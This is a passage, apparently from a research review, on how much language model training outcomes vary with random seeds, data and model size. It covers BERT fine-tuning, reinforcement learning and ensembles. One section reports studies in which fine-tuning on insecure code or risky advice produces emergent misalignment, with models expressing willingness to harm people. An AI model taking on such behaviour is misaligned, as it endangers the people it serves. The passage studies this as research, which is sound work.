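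On ordinary questions, these fine-tuned BERT copies agreed with each other more than separately pretrained models do. If the three answers are about equally common, their 93.1% agreement gives a κ of about 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for the PolyPythias models on their tests. The comparison favours the BERT copies because they shared pretrained weights and had been trained on the task. Even so, the instability of fine-tuning mostly consisted of failed runs and unpredictable behaviour on unusual inputs, rather than inconsistent answers to ordinary questions.

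Pretraining may allow fewer such shortcuts because its data is so broad. A model that ignores who did what to whom will predict the next word badly in many ordinary sentences, which raises its loss. In a narrow fine-tuning task, the same flaw may have almost no effect on the loss.

### Which stage matters more as models grow?

To compare the two stages directly, researchers have to repeat both. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT models of five sizes, from 4 layers of 256 units to 24 layers of 1,024, with ten seeds at each size. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, producing 50 fine-tuned models per size and task.

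For a single question, let c be 1 if a model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If P is the pretraining seed and F the fine-tuning seed, the error rate splits into three parts:

error rate = (1 − E[c])² + Var_P(E_F[c]) + E_P(Var_F[c])

E is an average and Var a variance, taken over both seeds or only the one shown. The first term is the squared bias, as before. The second is pretraining variance, or how much the average accuracy of a pretrained model's fine-tuned copies varies across pretraining seeds. The third is fine-tuning variance, or how much accuracy varies among the fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model.

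Suppose fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model get a question right 90% of the time, and fine-tuned copies of another get it right 50% of the time, so the average is 70%. The squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09. The two pretrained models are each 0.2 from the average, so the pretraining variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The fine-tuning variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.17. The three parts add up to the error rate, 0.30.

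Five copies are too few to measure a pretrained model's average accuracy exactly, and the resulting noise would make the pretraining seed look more important than it is. Zhong and colleagues estimated this noise and subtracted it. Averaged over the MNLI test questions, their results were:

| Model | Layers × units | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
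| Mini | 4 × 256 | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| Small | 4 × 512 | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| Medium | 8 × 512 | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| Base | 12 × 768 | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| Large | 24 × 1,024 | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.050 |

Pretraining variance fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, while fine-tuning variance rose by about a fifth, and the total barely changed. Because the larger models made fewer mistakes overall, variance's share of their errors rose from about 21% to 31%. On this task, larger models improved mostly by reducing the errors that all runs share.

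The chance that exactly one of two runs answers a question correctly is twice the variance between them, so the variances can be converted into disagreement rates. Two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 10.7% of questions at the smallest size and 10.1% at the largest. When the runs shared a pretrained model, disagreement rose with size, from 7.2% to 8.6%. Sharing a pretrained model therefore removed about a third of the disagreement at the smallest size but only about 15% at the largest.

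This instability is in individual answers and did not come from failed runs. The largest model's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across its 50 runs, and a single failed run would have raised that to about 7. Changing only Base's fine-tuning seed changed whether the model was right on 8.5% of questions, compared with 11.5% for moving from Base to Large.

### Allowing for accuracy

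Models with higher accuracy have less room to vary, as do models with lower loss, so pretraining variance could fall partly because larger models score better. To check this, Zhong and colleagues compared models of different sizes on questions with the same squared bias. On MNLI, larger models still had lower pretraining variance at every level of bias.

This check shows that fine-tuning accounts for a growing share of the variance, but it can't show whether total variance falls, because answers are scored only as right or wrong. If a fraction m of runs get a question right, the squared bias is (1 − m)² and the total variance is m(1 − m), so holding the bias fixed also fixes the total. Any drop in pretraining variance must then appear as a rise in fine-tuning variance. Zhong and colleagues also scored each answer by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.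 With this score, holding the bias fixed doesn't fix the total variance, and the trend was the same.

Some of the findings also held on the other two tasks: SST-2, a version of the film review task, and QQP, where the model judges whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Larger models generally had higher fine-tuning variance, although Mini and Medium broke the pattern on SST-2. Fine-tuning variance was two to eight times pretraining variance, and the ratio was higher for larger models. Large always had lower pretraining variance than Base, but the order of the smaller models changed with the task and the scoring method, so the steady fall in pretraining variance across all five sizes was specific to MNLI.

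It is not clear why fine-tuning variance rose. Zhong and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each model size, so those settings may have contributed. Their decomposition covers ordinary test questions, not unusual ones like those in HANS, so it can't settle whether McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies would have varied even more, as they suspected, if each had come from its own pretraining run. The largest model Zhong and colleagues tested was the size of BERT-large, far smaller than the models with billions of parameters that developers now fine-tune.

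## Does fine-tuning become more repeatable in models with billions of parameters?

Nobody has shown that fine-tuning becomes more repeatable in models with billions of parameters. In these models, general test scores barely change with the random seed, and some simple habits learned from the data don't change at all. But narrower behaviours, including harmful ones, can still differ a lot between seeds, even in a model with 671 billion parameters. Researchers have repeated too few runs to show whether these differences grow or shrink with model size. There is even less evidence on reinforcement learning, where we might expect runs to diverge more because the model generates its own training data.

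Most of the recent studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Zhong and colleagues found that fine-tuning variance rose with model size up to BERT-large, but the BERT experiments trained every weight, so it is hard to tell whether the rise continues in models with billions of parameters.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

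Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions. The training data contained no such answers, so emergent misalignment is a good case for studying differences between runs.

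In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, for about 43 steps each. Every copy then completed 240 sentences, including "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. They measured the effect of the insecure code by subtracting the insecure copy's average score from the secure copy's.

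The study used two seeds, 100 and 200. A dagger marks effects significant at the 5% level, and the last column is the difference between the seeds.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06† | 4.42† | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29† | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02† | 1.21† | 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
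| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06† | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37† | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00† | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | no result | |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed emergent misalignment on both seeds. They are the only instruction-tuned models above 200 billion parameters, meaning they had already been trained to follow requests. Three other models showed the effect on only one seed, and all three appear to be base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1, so size alone doesn't make the result consistent.

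The paper's text and summary table disagree on the number of models. The text describes 11, of which two show a consistent effect, three an inconsistent one and six none. The table lists seven with no effect. The extra model is Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed and so could not have counted as consistent. The headline figure of 2 in 12 should be 2 in 11.

Larger models showed stronger emergent misalignment on average. With fine-tuning on code, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that a couple of very large models could be driving this result. When they fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90. These correlations don't show whether the effect becomes more repeatable with size, because a strong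 effect could still be erratic.

### Why two seeds are too few

The 11 models with two seeds provide only weak evidence that fine-tuning gets less repeatable with size. The largest gap between seeds is in one of the two largest models, and the smallest is in a model with 8 billion parameters. But the rank correlation between size and gap is only about 0.39, and chance would produce one at least that far from zero nearly a quarter of the time.

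Two runs provide very little information about variance. The best estimate of the standard deviation is the gap between them divided by √2, which is 0.96 for DeepSeek-V3.1. If the effects are normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval is 0.43 to about 31. The scale only goes up to 10, so the two runs put no useful upper limit on the standard deviation.

Comparing two models is at least as hard. The gap for DeepSeek-V3.1 is about seven times the gap for Qwen3-235B, but if both models had the same seed variance, one gap would still be at least seven times the other about 18% of the time.

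A significant result on one seed and a non-significant result on another do not show that the seeds differ. If the true effect is the same on both seeds and the test has a 50% chance of detecting it each time, the test will detect it on exactly one seed half the time.

We can check this roughly by estimating the standard errors of the effects from their p-values. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the standard errors are about 1.1 and 0.9, so chance would produce a gap of 0.95 or more about half the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the p-value on the first seed was 0.051, just above the threshold. If the second effect is about as uncertain as the first, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between its two seeds about one time in seven.

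The clearest difference between seeds that we can check this way is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein count as having no emergent misalignment. Its effect was 0.33 on one seed and −0.37 on the other, and sampling noise would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 times. This suggests that the seeds differ, but the evidence is weaker because we looked at 11 models and because the calculation treats three completions of the same sentence as independent.

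A larger effect also has more room to vary. If small models never become misaligned, runs with different seeds will all give the same result, whereas a model close to the threshold for a behaviour might vary the most. A trend in the gaps could therefore come from the strength of the effect, with no change in how sensitive training is to chance. Each figure in the table compares two fine-tuned copies, so chance in the secure copy's training also adds to the gap.

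### Similar outcomes at different times

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, which show whether different seeds learned things in the same order. For each seed, they identified the last checkpoint before the insecure copy became significantly less aligned than the secure one. In DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 on both seeds. In Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other, though the final effects were close.

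The order differed more between seeds on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had completely learned to write insecure code by step 20, before it became measurably less truthful. On the other, the last checkpoint before its truthfulness measurably fell was step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task. At the same point in its own training, Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the task on one seed and had made no progress on the other.

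These dates are uncertain because a noisy test can miss a change that has already happened. But they matter in practice because Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early to avoid emergent misalignment. In five of the seven runs where emergent misalignment appeared, stopping early kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A stopping point that is safe with one seed could still be too late with another.

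TruthfulQA also gives different results for which models are consistent across seeds. Truthfulness fell on both seeds in four models, two with 671 billion parameters, one with 70 billion and one with 8 billion. It fell on only one seed in five others, including Qwen3-235B, whose alignment scores had fallen on both. If fine-tuning became steadily more or less repeatable with size, we would expect the two measures to agree more closely.

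### Changing the learning schedule

Researchers can also look for path dependence by deliberately varying how a model is trained. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it.

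The researchers looked for a run that had learned the financial advice at least as well as another but was less misaligned, since such a run might have found a different solution to the same task. Among all pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, they reported the largest difference in alignment score.

On 320 questions about harmful topics, the largest difference was only 1.5 points out of 100, and on 200 general questions it was 4.1. Runs with a lower loss on the financial advice were usually more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 on the 320 questions. So none of the schedules taught the task well without also causing misalignment. Zhang and colleagues say that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that cause the same problem. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who had found that models learn to be broadly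 misaligned more easily than to be misaligned in one narrow area.

The runs differed much more on short tests, with gaps reaching 16 to 17 points on a set of 24 questions. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the small number of questions. But each run answered every question 100 times, and over 2,400 answers, random sampling would typically shift a run's average by at most about 1 point. Unless the scoring was inconsistent, the runs did behave differently on those 24 questions. These differences apparently cancel over hundreds of questions, much as pretrained models with similar scores disagree on individual answers.

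This is fairly good evidence that, for this model and dataset, the schedule doesn't determine the overall level of misalignment once the loss is similar. But it covers only one model size, so it can't show a trend, and it varies the schedule rather than the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein found a much larger effect from changing the learning rate itself. Cutting it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o reduced the effect of insecure code from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

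### How much comes from the pretrained model?

If pretraining largely fixes a model's behaviour, the fine-tuning seed can change less. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict 20 to 50% of the variation in how misaligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* tested the same idea on 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing a higher number after seeing an irrelevant high number. The experiments fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three seeds for each combination. This showed whether models with the same pretraining or models with the same instructions had more similar biases.

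Pretraining affected the models' biases more than the instructions used for fine-tuning did. Each model had 32 bias scores, and the distance between two models' sets of scores measured how much they differed. On average, models were 11% closer if they shared pretraining, but only 4% closer if they shared instructions. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

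The study concludes that the fine-tuning seed has only a small influence, but its influence appears larger in the scores for individual biases. These scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the usual human bias. The table compares some of them with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and T5 fine-tuned on Flan.

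| Model and measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, MMLU accuracy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| OLMo, status quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, negativity bias | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| T5, MMLU accuracy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| T5, belief bias | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| T5, endowment effect | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |

OLMo shows a strong bias against the status quo with one random seed and a bias toward it with another. These are among the more extreme examples, but the variation is also large on average. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds averages about 0.10 for OLMo, nearly as large as the average size of a bias, 0.11. For T5, the standard deviation is larger than the average bias, at 0.13 compared with 0.09. Testing one fine-tuned copy would therefore tell a developer little about many of the biases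 in a copy trained with another seed.

Both findings can be true because comparing whole lists combines weak tendencies across many biases and many models. The pretrained model detectably affects the overall pattern even when the seed strongly affects each individual score. This experiment also doesn't measure pretraining variance in the earlier sense, because OLMo and T5 differ in design and training text, not just in random seed.

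### Stable habits and unstable scores

A larger and more recent example shows the same split between stable and unstable behaviour. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three LoRA fine-tuning runs on a 35-billion-parameter model, which differed only in their seed. The runs were meant to make the model reason in Greek before answering. All three resulting models did so every time, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

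The model's test scores were much less stable. They varied more between the three seeds than in response to any change to the data or training recipe the study tested. Someone who tried each recipe once could easily have mistaken a lucky seed for a better recipe.

A plausible explanation is that every training example shows which language to use and roughly how long to reason, so every run gets the same clear signal about both. But getting a hard question right depends on many abilities that fine-tuning affects only indirectly. If this explanation is correct, repeatability depends on how directly the data specifies a behaviour, and a larger model won't necessarily be more repeatable when the data leaves the behaviour unspecified.

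The model's design may also matter. It is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A small change in training could reroute tokens and so have a larger effect on the output, but nobody has established whether this happens. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are also mixtures of experts, which makes it even harder to attribute their seed gaps to size.

### Small changes in the data

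A model can behave the same way with every seed and still be very sensitive to its data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. They also ran the sequence starting and ending with safe advice.

At first, the order of training seemed to have a lasting effect. The model quickly became misaligned when trained on the risky advice, and just 40 examples of safe advice reversed most of the misalignment. When Rao and colleagues then trained it on the risky advice again, it stayed aligned. One round of safe training seemed to have protected the model. That would be strong path dependence, because the same final stage of training had different results depending on what came before.

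But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match, they could misalign the model again after the safe round, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared. The apparent protection had depended on a difference in length unrelated to safety. The trends were similar for medical advice.

The experiment therefore gives mixed evidence, because it removes one apparent case of a model's history having a lasting effect but shows that a seemingly trivial property of the data can change the outcome. Two laboratories could both train on "safe financial advice" and get different results because one wrote longer answers. This matches sensitivity to small changes in the setup, the second of Hebbar and Hubinger's eight properties. Repeating the run with new seeds would not reveal it.

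A commenter under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* explains why testing different random seeds can miss this kind of sensitivity. If a training process has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of reaching an outcome from random starting weights, running a practical number of seeds would almost certainly not produce it. But reaching it takes only about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, and a simple change to the training procedure can provide that much.

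The commenter gives the example of a small network that learns to separate two classes of points. Penalizing large weights for only the first 100 steps changed the boundary between the classes, and the change lasted for at least 5,000 steps without the penalty. Another commenter accepted that such interventions probably work but would not call this path dependence, because ordinary runs would almost never follow that path. Which definition is more useful depends on the question. A developer repeating a fixed recipe mostly needs to know how seeds affect the result, while one who changes the recipe with every new model also needs to know the effect of small interventions.

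### Separating training noise from test noise

Developers now widely use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts at a task, to improve reasoning. Measuring how repeatable it is would require comparing several training runs, but the test results are noisy because a reasoning model usually chooses its words partly at random and can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

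In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers. Scores still varied widely on two mathematics competitions, AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and AMC'23, which has 40. One extra correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

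Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in scores. The upper figure probably refers to the range of scores, because the standard deviation for 30 independent answers can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Even so, the noise was large enough to account for the gains reported for several reinforcement learning methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Running the same model on different computers also changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

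Test error does not measure how much two training runs differ, though it is sometimes mistaken for evidence about training. If two equally good models each have a typical test error of 8 points, their scores will typically differ by about 11 points, since the errors combine as √(8² + 8²). A researcher would have to subtract that noise before attributing any of the difference to training.

Evaluation noise shrinks with more questions and more attempts at each one. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested models on four competitions, with eight attempts at each question. Across three evaluation seeds, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0, 35.1 and 35.3, while a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.5, 62.2 and 63.1. The standard deviation is about 0.7 points for both, so this much testing could detect a difference of several points between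 training runs.

### A predictable curve from one run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning can progress very predictably. They modelled the average share of problems solved, R, after an amount of computation C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, it reaches 40% at C_mid.

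Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted a curve to the first half of the run, and correctly predicted the second half. This shows that an observer can forecast a run's average score from its halfway point, which is another of Hebbar and Hubinger's properties, but it doesn't show that a second run would follow the same curve. Each run could be predictable and still level off at a different score, and two runs that level off at the same score could solve different problems.

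Many choices in the training recipe mainly changed how quickly a run approached the ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. One was the precision of the arithmetic in the last layer. The system used one program to generate answers and another to update the weights, and because of rounding, the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. More precise arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some other choices made training unstable once it ran for long enough. A small technical difference between two laboratories could therefore lead to large differences in their results, even if each could repeat its own.

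### When a model creates its own training data

Pretraining runs of the same recipe all use the same text regardless of the model's outputs, but in reinforcement learning the model's behaviour determines what it learns from next. Another commenter under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expected this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems, and therefore thought the answer might differ between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

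An early difference can grow under the recipe that Khatri and colleagues used. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all 16 are wrong, none is above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

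1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

Suppose one of two identical runs happens to solve a problem. If learning from that success raises its chance to 5% per attempt, it has a 56% chance of at least one success the next time it sees the problem, while the other run still has only a 15% chance. The lucky run will probably learn from the problem again and increase its lead, and the method it found may also help with other problems.

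Runs can also diverge when two methods work equally well. A simple model of this is an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the final share is almost always close to a half, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

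Real training differs from the urn, partly because it compares answers with the group average. But as in the urn, early luck has a large effect when each update is large compared with the model's existing preferences, and the model's starting point largely decides the result when those preferences are strong and updates are small.

Rewards can also make diverging runs more similar again. If one of two methods succeeds more often, every run that keeps trying both should gradually come to favour it. But a run may stop trying the better method before it has had enough successes to learn from. Khatri and colleagues included a setting that other developers use to prevent this loss of variety. That setting may make runs more repeatable as well as more effective.

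It is unclear whether reinforcement learning becomes more repeatable as models grow. On a fixed set of problems, a more capable model should depend less on luck. If it already solves a problem 20% of the time, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so nearly every run has a success to learn from. But developers tend to give more capable models harder problems, which lowers the success rate. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to repeat reinforcement learning with several seeds at several model sizes, both on the same problems and on problems matched to each model's ability.

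## Does more data reduce the differences between runs?

More data seems to make separate runs more alike, but only about as much as we would expect from the lower error it brings. Extra passes over the same data don't have this effect and may make runs less alike. When two rules both fit the training examples, more examples of the same kind can't determine which rule a run learns, so the kind of data can matter more than the amount.

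### Larger fine-tuning datasets

When Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, scores varied least on the task with the largest training set. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, looked for this pattern across 13 tasks, with training sets of 250 to 364,000 examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT-large, with five seeds on each task, then measured the standard deviation of the scores and how often models trained with two different seeds gave the same answer to a test question.

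Training-set size had a correlation of −0.25 with the standard deviation of scores and 0.41 with agreement on individual answers. Both correlations suggest that runs are more consistent with more data. But with only 13 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.70 to 0.35 for scores and from −0.18 to 0.78 for answers, so the results are compatible with either a strong effect of data size or no effect.

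The tasks also differ in much more than size, as these eight show:

| Task | Training examples | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Same answer from two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 400 | 73.2% | 12.8 | 67.6% |
| RTE, GLUE version | 2,490 | 84.0% | 0.5 | 92.8% |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 2,500 | 69.6% | 18.2 | 71.8% |
| WiC | 5,428 | 68.4% | 2.8 | 79.1% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 85.1% | 0.2 | 94.8% |
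| MultiRC | 27,243 | 79.0% | 12.2 | 76.2% |
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 95.7% | 0.7 | 98.1% |
| QQP | 363,846 | 92.0% | 0.1 | 96.0% |

RTE appears twice because it belongs to two collections of tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. The standard deviation was 0.5 points on one version and 18.2 on the other, and the amount of data can't explain that gap because the two have almost the same number of training examples. One difference is that the runs with the larger deviation used twice the learning rate, and Mosbach and colleagues had found that overly large early steps can make a run fail.

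A failed run also seems to explain why MultiRC is the main exception among the larger datasets. In this task, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. On average, the five runs accepted 68% of the correct answers, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Those figures fit four runs that accepted about 85% and one that accepted none. The correlation with score variance therefore reflects both how often runs fail and how much the successful ones differ.

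Even among successful runs, a smaller spread in scores doesn't show that more training data helped, because tasks with large training sets often have large test sets too. QQP has about 40,000 test questions, and two seeds disagreed on 4% of them. If the runs were equally good, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of

√(0.04 / (2 × 40,000)) ≈ 0.0007

That is 0.07 points, exactly the figure that Zhou and colleagues report.

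Agreement on individual answers is a fairer measure, since a longer test doesn't raise it. It was higher on SST-2 and QQP than on the steadier version of RTE, but so was accuracy. Two seeds disagreed on 7.2% of RTE questions, and a typical run got 16% wrong. On QQP, two seeds disagreed on 4%, and a typical run got 8% wrong. Disagreement was therefore a little under half the error rate on RTE and half on QQP, even though QQP's training set is 146 times larger. If the extra data made the runs agree more, it apparently did so by making them more accurate.

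A cleaner test varies the amount of data within one task. When Mosbach and colleagues did this without reducing the number of training steps, results from the smaller datasets were almost as stable as those from the larger ones.

### What averaging reveals

The best evidence on pretraining with scarce data comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. To study how to train a language model when computing power is plentiful but text is not, they trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, going over the text 16 times. Across five seeds, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats, compared with 0.0076 when only the initialization varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Five runs are too few to rank these figures, but either source of randomness alone was clearly enough to produce most of the spread.

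The runs learned different things, even though their losses had a spread of only 0.008 around an average of about 3.57 nats. Averaging their predictions shows this, because the average would be no better than any single run if they had all learned the same thing. Kim and colleagues combined the predictions of K separately trained models by the same method that gave q̄ earlier, so with very many models, the gain from averaging equals the scatter, the part of the excess loss that differs between runs.

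The excess loss of the ensemble fell roughly as 1/K, so two models captured about half of the possible gain and eight captured about seven eighths. For infinitely many models, the fitted curve gives a loss of 3.34. The scatter is the difference from 3.57, or 0.23 nats, nearly 30 times the standard deviation of the loss. Two of these runs would differ by roughly twice that, or almost half a nat per token. The healthy 410-million-parameter Pythia runs, which trained on 1,500 times as much text, differed by about a third of a nat. (This is a loose comparison, because the models also differ in size, text and tokens.)

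Averaging helps much only when the models learn separately, so the gain doesn't simply come from having more parameters. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, as parts of one system, and beat a single model by only 0.02 nats. They point to an explanation by Allen-Zhu and Li, who argued that data often contains several features, each enough to get most answers right. For example, a model might recognise a recipe by its list of quantities or by its verbs. Each run tends to learn only some of these features, and chance influences which ones.

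Researchers often compare an ensemble with one larger model to find the best use of a computing budget, so ensemble results need careful reading. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates the gain from pooling several models from the improvement a single model would get with the same budget. Only the gain from pooling measures how differently the runs learned.

### How the gain changes with data and model size

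Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. For each amount of data, they estimated the lowest loss that a single model could reach with unlimited parameters, and the lowest that an unlimited ensemble of such models could reach. At 200 million tokens, the estimates were 3.43 and 3.17. They then fitted a curve to each set of estimates:

loss = E + A / D^α

Here D is the number of tokens, E is the loss that remains with unlimited data, and A and α are fitted constants. The exponent α was between 0.23 and 0.24 for both single models and ensembles, and E was about 1.9.

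With E at 1.9, the excess loss at 200 million tokens is about 1.53 for a single model and 1.27 for the ensemble, so averaging removes about a sixth of the excess. Because both curves fall at the same rate, that fraction would be the same at any amount of data. The gap of 0.26 nats would shrink to about 0.16 with 8 times as much text, and to half its size with about 19 times as much. On this evidence, runs grow more alike as data grows, but only as fast as their excess loss falls.

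That is better than the result for small fixed-width networks, where initialization accounted for a growing share of the error as data increased. But the estimates are extrapolated from other extrapolations, and Kim and colleagues advise treating them as rough. The 0.26 nats also understates the scatter within the ensemble, because each member used settings that make it worse on its own.

Larger models did not remove the differences between runs when data was scarce. Otherwise, averaging would add nothing once models were large enough, and the two estimates at 200 million tokens would be the same. Averaging five models also raised accuracy across three tests, by 3.2 points at 150 million parameters, 4.5 at 300 million, 4.4 at 600 million and 5.5 at 1.4 billion. The individual scores have standard errors of about 0.7 points and the settings changed with size, so these gains are weak evidence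 that larger models differ more. But they are hard to reconcile with larger models differing much less.

The differences were also large when Kim and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same 4 billion tokens. One copy averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, while an ensemble combining what eight copies had learned averaged 40.6%. The ensemble did slightly better than a single copy trained once through the full 73 billion tokens, about 18 times as much data, which scored 39.2% with a more conventional recipe.

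### New examples and repeated ones

New examples can reduce the differences between runs when the runs disagree on them, because training then corrects the run that is wrong. Repeating an example that both runs already fit changes little, even if they fit it for different reasons.

Repeating the data may even increase the differences between runs. Kim and colleagues found that the best settings for a single model were not the best for a large ensemble. When they doubled the number of passes over the data from 16 to 32 and halved the weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero), the loss of a single 300-million-parameter model rose from 3.57 to 3.71, but the estimated loss of an unlimited ensemble fell from 3.34 to 3.27. The gap between the two losses, which measures the scatter between runs, nearly doubled from 0.23 to 0.44 nats. Both settings changed at once, so the extra passes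 may not be the main cause, but the runs did not become more similar with them.

An image classifier's starting weights can still affect its accuracy after long training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* trained networks on a fixed set of 40,000 small images and varied the size of the starting weights. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every network learned at least 99.5% of its training images. Yet average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left a gap of about 26 points, although the longer experiment used only one seed.

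A simple example shows why repetition didn't help. Suppose a network has two weights, and its prediction depends only on their product, which should be 1. Weights of 1 and 1 give zero error, and so do weights of 4 and ¼, so more passes over the data won't change either pair. Weight decay gradually pulls 4 and ¼ towards 1 and 1, which have a smaller sum of squares.

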